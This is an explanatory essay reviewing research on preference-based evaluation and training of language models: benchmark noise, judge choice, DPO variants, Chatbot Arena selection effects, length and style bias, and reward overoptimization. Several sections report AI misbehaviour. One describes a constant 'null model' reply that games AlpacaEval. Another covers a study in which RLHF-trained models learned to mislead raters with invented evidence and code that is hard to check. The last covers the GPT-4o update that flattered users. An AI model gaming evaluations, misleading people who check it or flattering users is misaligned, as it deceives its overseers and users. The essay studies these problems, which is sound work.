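Some noise remains even then. While building Olmo 3, an open language model, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI ran 14 models three times each on the same benchmarks. According to Lambert, scores on AlpacaEval 3 had a standard deviation of 1.24 points from run to run. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of 1.24 × √2, or about 1.75 points, and two equally good models will differ by more than 3.4 points about one time in twenty. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a one-point gap between scores in two press releases is noise. GPQA, a set of hard science questions with fixed answers, was noisier, at 1.48 points, so the problem isn't limited to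 preference tests.

Changing the judge moves scores much more. Dubois and colleagues had three language models judge the same five models on AlpacaEval. Mistral Large scored 28% when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, 33% with GPT-4 Turbo and 46% when it judged itself. Yet all three judges put the five models in the same order, and Mistral Large ranked two rivals above itself. Hardt likewise found that rankings on image benchmarks carry over even though scores don't. The five models on AlpacaEval were far apart in ability, though, and people who invent training methods usually need to compare models that are much closer.

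Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, found that rankings of closer models can be much less stable. They tested the models released by the SimPO team, which shared an 8-billion-parameter base and differed in their preference training. OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as Arena-Hard's judge, so they had GPT-4.1 judge the models on the original prompts. The baseline, which had only learned to imitate demonstrations, scored 26.4%. All eight preference-trained models scored lower, from 22.4% down to 7.7%, although the same kind of training raises scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. SimPO still beat DPO, by 20.1% to 16.3%. On a newer set of hard prompts, SimPO and DPO both scored about 2%, and the baseline again scored highest, at 9.2%.

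Qu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, which they report in an appendix to a paper about something else. It may have a mundane cause, such as a formatting mistake. If the reversal is real, changing the judge turned a gain into a loss for a whole family of methods. Either way, researchers can no longer add new models to the old Arena-Hard results under the original conditions, because the company that owned the judge withdrew it.

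### Which training method was best

After DPO appeared in 2023, researchers published one variant after another, usually with a table in which the new one scored highest. By mid-2024, TRL, a popular software library for this kind of training, offered seven loss functions for DPO alone. Lambert, who had helped build the library, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that progress in a new field tends to feel "horizontal and expansive, rather than forward" because so many people are making their first contribution. He thought that open researchers now needed to study fewer algorithms and datasets in more depth.

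He had just worked on a study that tried to do this, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The study started from one 13-billion-parameter model, changed one component of its preference training at a time, and scored the results on 11 benchmarks. Only two of these, both versions of AlpacaEval, were preference tests.

Preference data mattered more than the training method. Models trained with DPO on each of 14 datasets had average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the starting model. The lowest score came from training on Chatbot Arena votes, mainly because the model became much less safe. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in standard RLHF, beat DPO by only 0.7 points on average across five datasets. It did better at coding and worse at truthfulness.

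Results for reward models added up less well, because a better reward model didn't always produce a better language model. Ivison and colleagues trained two reward models of the same size on different amounts of data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, one scored 79.8 and the other 61.0. But the language model trained with the higher-scoring reward model averaged 61.6 across the 11 benchmarks, while the one trained with the lower-scoring reward model averaged 62.2.

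Members of the Chatbot Arena team looked for tests that predict how well a reward model will work in training. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of nine reward models, then put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The best predictor of a trained model's rating was how often its reward model had agreed with individual human votes. How well the reward model ranked whole language models had almost no predictive value. Nine reward models is a small sample, but the result could help other researchers avoid training a large model with a bad reward.

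Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with seven other methods, including SimPO. They started every method from the same models and data and tuned each over at least six values of its main setting and four learning rates. Many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and the other methods mostly did about as well as DPO or worse. This agrees with Zhang and Ranganath's finding that how well an objective is optimized matters more than which objective is chosen.

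One rival, ORPO, shows how such advantages can appear in one experiment and disappear in another. Its inventors designed it to combine imitation and preference training in a single stage. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used it that way, it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval. When they did the imitation training first, it scored 24.1%, slightly more than DPO's 23.4%. Qu and colleagues, working with a similar model, got 6.4% for ORPO and 19.2% for DPO. Reading only one of these papers would therefore give a very different opinion of ORPO than reading only the other.

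A weak baseline can also make a new method look good. DPO has a setting, β, that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Qu and colleagues' DPO model scored 19.2% on AlpacaEval with β at 0.01 and 8.7% with β at 0.1. Their own method beat DPO by 3.5 points when both started from the better value. Using the worse value for the baseline would have lowered its score by 10.5 points, three times the new method's gain. Mahadik (2026) also found in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that DPO depends strongly on such settings, and concludes that researchers have to tune it separately for each model, dataset and evaluation.

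Some evidence also comes from outside preference testing. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which none of four alternatives to DPO consistently beat it at writing Amazon reviews. The reviews were scored mainly by how closely their wording matched a reference text.

This partly supports the critics, because many of the small gains that papers reported seem to have come from uneven tuning. But Gorbatovski and colleagues also found a difference that lasted. Some methods, including DPO and SimPO, use only the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Others raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. With an 8-billion-parameter model, all four methods that used the gap beat all four that didn't. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups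 of four, so the chance of this exact division by luck is 1 in 70. The same division appeared with a model from another company, and methods that used the gap did at least as well on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers needed a common benchmark to find this, even if most earlier papers that used it were comparing noise and tuning.

### What the methods taught the models

Researchers were also wrong about why some of these methods worked. They usually explained that preference training teaches a model to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this on stored pairs of answers. Most preference-trained models ordered less than 60% of the pairs correctly, while guessing would usually get 50% right.

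Part of the reason is that DPO and RLHF both tie a model to its starting point. If either method worked perfectly, and raters' preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, the result would be

P(preferred) / P(rejected) after training = P(preferred) / P(rejected) before training × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β)

where a is the share of raters who like the preferred answer better. Suppose the starting model makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and 75% of raters disagree with it. Then a / (1 − a) is 3. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the ratio by 3², or 9, and the trained model still favours the wrong answer by about 2 to 1. With β at 0.1, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the order flips easily.

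Real models fell well short of even this ideal. Zephyr, a popular open model trained with DPO, ranked 54% of pairs correctly after an adjustment for length, whereas perfect training would typically have reached about 98%. Chen and colleagues showed mathematically that DPO has difficulty correcting even mild ranking mistakes in the starting model, and in their experiments it rarely corrected them.

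"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but once the model had moved far from its starting point, one went up as the other went down. A model can therefore win more comparisons without having learned the ranking it was meant to learn. Researchers can still accumulate training recipes this way, but without a correct explanation of why a recipe works, it is hard to tell which parts to keep when the model or the data changes.

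### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids some of these problems because one organization runs all the comparisons. But Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that the Arena's ratings were distorted in other ways. Several of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They analyzed about two million comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model under disguised names, then publish only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it launched Llama 4.

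Submitting several versions of a model and keeping the highest rating can raise a score even if the versions are all the same. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, which means a standard deviation of about 11. If a company submitted 27 identical copies and chose the highest rating, that rating would on average be about two standard deviations too high, or a little over 20 points. A 20-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 53% under the Elo formula.

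LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but the complaint was that companies could take advantage of ordinary noise. LMArena argued more convincingly that people keep voting after a model comes out, and the new votes gradually remove the effect of a lucky start. It estimated the advantage at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected to the study's much larger estimate of about 100 points, because that came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. The study is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

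New votes don't remove the advantage if the versions really differ. A company that tests 27 versions learns which one voters like best and can release it. LMArena considers this a good thing, since a benchmark should help people find the best model. Critics of preference metrics would answer that the version voters like best may not be the best version. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first reply skipped over the cherry-picking. He thought letting companies hide their other scores gave them a reason to game the system and deprived everyone else of useful information.

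The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Chatbot Arena's data. To measure how much training on this data helps, they fine-tuned a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and no human voters, so the result is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself. That argument was awkward for LMArena because members of its own team had promoted Arena-Hard as a good predictor of Chatbot Arena's rankings.

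One of the sharper disagreements was mostly about definitions. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and criticized the study for putting it at 8.8%. But the study's figure covers only fully open-source models. The study lists models with published weights separately, at 29.7%, and the two categories together make 38.5%.

LMArena said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use them. It promised to state more clearly when it retired models, and to mark a model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. In the older rankings, a lead of 10 or 20 points could be due to luck and selection, but luck alone is very unlikely to produce a lead of 100.

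### How much of the gain was length

The best-documented flaw in preference metrics is that they favor longer answers, and researchers have had time to correct it and test the corrections. Several teams had noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but most treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of RLHF's improvement came from longer answers.

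Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on three public preference datasets. They then sorted answers from before and after training into groups of similar length and compared the reward within each group, to see how much of the increase came from longer answers. Suppose long answers always earn a reward of 1 and short ones 0, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though answers of any given length earn the same reward as before.

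Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

An answer of exactly the target length earns a reward of 1, and the reward falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. A further check skipped the reinforcement learning. The original model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the longest was kept.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
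|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data | questions answered from the web | technical questions | conversations |
| Source of preferences | human raters | website votes | generated automatically |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
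| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates are against the model before PPO, and language models judged the answers instead of humans. On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. On all three datasets, the length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons.

RLHF did more than make answers longer. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers did much worse than training for length, even though the picked answers were longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive. But no one could have told from the win rates alone which models had learned from human preferences and which had learned from a formula based only on length.

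Human voters like length too. Frick and colleagues tested a rule that picks the longer answer. On hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, it agreed with the voters about 60% of the time, more often than five of the trained reward models did. But it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

### Predicting the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval's designers knew from the start that their judge tended to rate long answers higher. They didn't correct for this because people seemed to have the same bias in the data the designers had looked at. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, they saw models exploit the bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues therefore tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

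They began by fitting a regression to the judge's past verdicts. For a model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, it predicts

P(judge prefers m) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh( (length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model's loss. The θ terms stand for the general quality of each model. In the middle term, φ is the effect of length for this pair of models, and s is the standard deviation of the differences in length. The function tanh levels off, so an extra paragraph matters less when an answer is already much longer than its rival. The last term allows for prompts of different difficulty, γ_x, which some models handle better than others.

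If both answers have the same length, the middle term is zero. The corrected score is what remains, averaged over the prompts:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

If the quality and difficulty terms for a prompt add up to −0.4 and the length term is +0.6, the regression predicts that the judge will prefer the model's answer with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. Without the length term, the probability would be σ(−0.4), or 40%.

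To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be as brief as possible or to give as much detail as possible. Without the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% when it was brief to 64.3% when it was verbose. With the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, since very short answers can leave out things people need.

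The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The estimated p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

The team then tested whether its correction could be gamed by cutting nearly all of a model's answers down to a few characters. Those answers won only 3.7% of the time, but the regression attributed the losses to their shortness and gave the model a corrected score of 25.9%. An extra penalty on large values of φ lowered this to 12.2% without noticeably affecting the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated.

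Later in 2024, in the blog post *Does Style Matter?*, Chatbot Arena's operators applied a similar adjustment to human votes. Their version, style control, covers formatting as well as length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) supports including formatting. It found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models were all biased towards features such as lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that models could exploit this bias to rise in the rankings of both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena.

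Corrections like these assume that the judge should ignore length, which isn't always right. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that length affects judges partly because longer answers contain more information. They propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which avoids estimating the effect of length with a regression.

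### A constant reply that beat the benchmark

In October 2024, six months after the length correction came out, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, showed that AlpacaEval could still be gamed. The team tested a "null model" that gave the same reply to every prompt, and they wrote that reply without access to the benchmarks' prompts. The null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, nearly twice the SimPO model's 44.7%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

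This was a deliberate attack, and anybody who read a few of the replies would have noticed it. It counts heavily against the claim by Dubois and colleagues that their corrected benchmark was "robust (hard to game)". They had tested the benchmark against verbose and truncated answers, and it could correct only for a bias that somebody had thought to put into the regression. The attack isn't evidence that the models on the leaderboard had cheated, or that their order was wrong.

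### Which corrections predicted something new

Lakatos's test is whether a revision predicts something beyond the failure that prompted it. The length correction passes, though not by a wide margin. Dubois and colleagues fitted it to a language model's judgments, and the corrected scores then agreed better than the uncorrected ones with human votes that hadn't been used in the fitting. The changes in rank also matched what one would expect from Singhal and colleagues' experiments. If RLHF had raised scores largely by making answers longer, models trained that way should have lost ground once length no longer counted. Open models that had gone through RLHF did fall furthest in rank, so in this case the results of two separate groups added up.

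The evidence from human votes has two weaknesses. First, Dubois and colleagues compared several length corrections partly by how well each matched Chatbot Arena, so the votes partly influenced which one they recommended. Second, Chatbot Arena's voters also like long answers. The better match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers even more than people do, but it can't reveal a bias that the judge and the voters share.

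The penalty on large values of φ only patched a failure, though to their credit the designers found it themselves. LMArena's provisional ratings are a similar patch. They make the leaderboard less misleading but yield no new predictions about the models.

Style control is harder to classify. Dubois and colleagues had already said that the same regression could handle other biases, so style control was a planned extension as well as a response to an embarrassment. Frick and colleagues provide a little independent evidence for it. When they switched to style-controlled ratings, a reward model's agreement with human votes became a slightly worse predictor of how well the trained model would do, while its ability to recognize correct answers predicted this as well as before. We would expect this result if style control removes something voters like that is unrelated to correctness. But the change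 was slight, and the evidence comes from the same nine reward models.

The constant reply calls for another correction, and Zheng, Pang and colleagues asked for mechanisms to prevent cheating. A filter that rejects identical replies would stop this trick, but it wouldn't help predict anything else. To count as clear progress, a correction would have to pass a harder test, such as whether the corrected scores predict which models do better on questions with known answers. A benchmark called SOS-Bench made this kind of comparison with the verdicts of LLM judges.

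## Did a higher win rate mean a better-aligned model?

A win rate can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To find out whether models with higher win rates were also better aligned, researchers needed evidence about the same models that didn't come from anyone's preferences. The easiest evidence of this kind to collect is results from tests with known answers.

### Preference scores and answer keys

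Many papers on preference training relied only or mainly on the verdicts of LLM judges, yet claimed in their abstracts to have made models better at reasoning or less harmful. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) checked whether those verdicts support such claims. It first compared eight leading models' scores on two preference tests with their scores on HELM and LiveBench, two large collections of questions with known answers. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise together perfectly.

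| | HELM | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.40 | 0.51 |

HELM and LiveBench correlated 0.94 with each other, and the two preference tests correlated 0.81. Tests of the same kind agreed best with each other, but we can't tell from that which kind to trust. With only eight models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.68 runs from about −0.05 to 0.94. Top models are also close in ability, which tends to weaken any correlation.

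To find out what the judges were rewarding, Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared each pair of answers on five criteria as well as overall. They used four judge models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Across the models under test, the overall score correlated most strongly with style (0.999), followed by completeness (0.96), correctness (0.88), safety (0.73) and conciseness (0.11).

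The near-perfect correlation for style doesn't prove that style drove the judge's preferences. The same judge gave all the ratings, so it may have marked an answer up for style because it already preferred that answer, or simply treated "style" as another word for "quality". Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria aren't independent. The correlation for correctness was also high, at 0.88, so models that the judge considered more correct did generally win more, though nobody checked its correctness ratings against an answer key.

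A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the answers themselves. The team took the answers of its highest-scoring model, altered them all in one way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

- Making the answers bland and repetitive lowered the model's score by 8%.
- Changing one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered it by 13%.
- Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%.
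- Rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

If the model had started with a score of 50, the false facts would have brought it down to 43.5 and the sarcasm to 2.

The sarcastic version changes the whole answer while the false one changes a single fact, so a fairer test would have included answers that were wrong throughout. GPT-4o mini was also a cheaper substitute for the benchmark's usual judge and may have missed errors that a stronger model would catch. Still, one reversed fact can make an answer useless or dangerous, while a rude but accurate answer is usually neither. A developer who cares about honesty would want a much larger penalty than 13%.

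### What preference training changed

SOS-Bench combines 19 existing tests that have known answers, with 152,380 items in total. Feuer and colleagues sorted the tests into world knowledge, instruction following and safety to measure whether a model is honest, helpful and harmless. They then compared models that had only learned to imitate good answers with the same models after DPO. All the models started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The rows name the imitation data.

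| | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, before and after DPO | 25.5, 24.5 | 43.8, 44.5 | 50.6, 51.0 | 4.3, 12.4 |
| Magpie, before and after DPO | 23.6, 21.8 | 36.6, 38.5 | 43.9, 48.9 | 18.0, 40.8 |
| UltraChat, before and after DPO | 23.2, 21.4 | 41.4, 39.4 | 47.9, 48.5 | 9.2, 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose in all three cases, and Magpie's more than doubled. World knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points each time, with a margin of error of about 0.5 on each score. The changes in instruction following were well within the margin of error. Safety clearly improved only for Magpie.

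The paper counts one model as better aligned than another if it does better on all three groups of tests. By that standard none of these models became better aligned, but that conclusion depends on treating world knowledge as honesty. Feuer and colleagues argue, correctly, that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. But a model can also know the truth and say something else, or know little and admit it. The first model would score higher on a quiz than the second, even though it is less honest.

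DPO made these small models much better at winning comparisons and slightly worse at factual questions, and only one of them became clearly safer. Someone who saw only the Arena-Hard column would have greatly overestimated how much had improved. However, the paper used a single set of preference data, and some other training methods did better than DPO.

### How much of the score is general ability

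In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had a different suspicion, that many so-called safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most across the models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests, so they used it as each model's capabilities score.

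They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and compared the rankings. The capabilities score had a rank correlation of 78.7% with MT-Bench and 62.1% with Chatbot Arena. For comparison, the tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Training compute, which is unrelated to the alignment method, predicted the two preference scores about as well as the capabilities score did.

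A company can therefore raise its preference scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety. For the same reason, GPT-4's win rate over GPT-3.5 may not show that it is better aligned.

Preference tests may still measure more than ability. A correlation of 0.62 means that the capabilities score accounts for about 38% of the variation in Chatbot Arena's ranking, and the rest could be alignment, style or noise. The correlation also compares different models, so it isn't evidence about before-and-after tests of a single model, like InstructGPT's. And we should expect some correlation, because a model that can't do a task can't do what its user wants.

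The two papers interpret similar numbers in opposite ways. Ren and colleagues think a correlation of 0.62 with general ability is too high for a test of alignment, while Feuer and colleagues think correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with answer keys are too low. The figures come from different models and slightly different formulas, but they are compatible. Voters apparently reward ability and something else, which neither paper shows to be alignment. Neither SOS-Bench nor the capabilities score tests how a model behaves when the context suggests that nobody will check.

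### Reward that rises and then falls

These correlations describe finished models, not what happens as developers optimize harder for a score, when Goodhart's law would apply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study, measured the effects of this optimization.

Asking people to judge a model at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and used the large reward model's score, called the "true reward" here, to check whether the answers were actually improving.

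The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favorite. The team needed a measure of how far this moves a model from its starting point, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new procedure gives, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average over answers. For best-of-n, this comes to

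KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

Picking the best of 4 answers gives a KL of about 0.64, and picking the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. The curves are simplest in terms of the square root of this number, d = √KL. Under best-of-n, true reward followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α describes how fast reward rises at first and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, true reward rises to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls and is back to zero at d = 10. At that point the model is no better than it was before anyone optimized it, though the small reward model may still be giving it rising scores.

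These values only illustrate the shape. To reach d = 5, the model would have to write about 200 billion answers to every prompt, but the experiments stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The team chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which counts in its favor by Lakatos's standard.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was

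R = d × (α − β × ln d)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, this peaks when d is about 2.7 and returns to zero when d is about 7.4. The two formulas need different coefficients because reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point for the same improvement.

Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons allowed more improvement before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

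Random error alone might not explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. The share of any gain in score that is real is then

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, so progress is slower than it appears, but more optimization never makes the answers worse. In the experiments it did make them worse, so the reward models' errors can't have been simple noise of this sort. Optimization was favoring particular kinds of answers that the reward model overrated.

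### What the curves say about win rates

These curves mainly concern the reward model, although people often cite them as evidence against preference metrics. The 6-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters, so a win rate would have revealed the problem in this experiment. Developers who regularly ask real people to compare the new model's answers with the old one's should see the win rate fall when the true reward falls, and can then stop optimizing.

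Later work on DPO fits this reading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's comparisons in place of the true reward. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so longer answers don't fully explain the problem.

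Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how much difference additional comparisons make. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution, and prove that the improvement over the starting model can't exceed

σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

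Here σ is the spread in answer quality, K is the KL divergence developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The square root appears because the best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ × √(2 ln m) above the average, a gap that grows very slowly as m increases. Allowing more divergence is like choosing from a longer list, but M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, so the tighter of these two limits caps the improvement.

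If p is 1% and K is large, the cap is about 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and about 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible improvement. The formula also implies that developers risk overoptimization if they let divergence grow faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable reward when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when they did. A plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. They haven't yet tested the rule on human preferences.

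More data thus delays overoptimization, though a large amount is needed. But the proof assumes that each comparison reflects the true quality of the answers, apart from random noise. If raters share a mistake, the "true reward" in all of these experiments already includes it.

### Learning to persuade the raters

Optimization can make a reward model's scores diverge from raters' judgments, and it can make raters' approval diverge from what they want. Win rates can reveal the first problem but not the second. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do essentially the same job, which is to score the quality of a text. Researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other but run into the same problems.

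In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a gap between raters' approval and correctness on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team trained two versions of this model, one with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a similar model wrote programs. Its reward depended only on the two easiest tests for each problem, because human raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

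The team then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. The table shows their results on the model's output from before and after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
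|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they weren't putting in less effort.

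After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, while the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test a rater tried. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the models to mislead people.

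Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work but found serious problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models were never given the passage, so they couldn't determine which answer was right. The language model was given only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right.

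Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two setups or the human study. The code for the programming task had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which was less severe but might have affected the results too.

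The original team replied that it had deliberately withheld information from the reward models because real raters don't have time to read long documents either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper didn't mention it, and raters' lack of time doesn't explain why the language model was missing the passage too. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary practice.

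The human results still show that approval can rise by 6 to 14 points without any real improvement, but not that this is usual. The rerun suggests that models mostly learn to answer correctly when they can and the reward depends on it. Neither team tested the case that worries critics most, in which the model can answer correctly but its judge can't check the answer. In the original setup, the model usually lacked the necessary information too, and in the corrected setup both the model and the judge had it.

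### The GPT-4o update

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

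OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought the new reward had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

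Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it at this stage. It weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

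This is the clearest case of a model that did well with users but was less aligned by its own developer's standards. It happened in a product used by a very large number of people, and no experimenter was trying to cause it. The critics had predicted almost exactly this, including the use of the same kind of approval for both training and testing.

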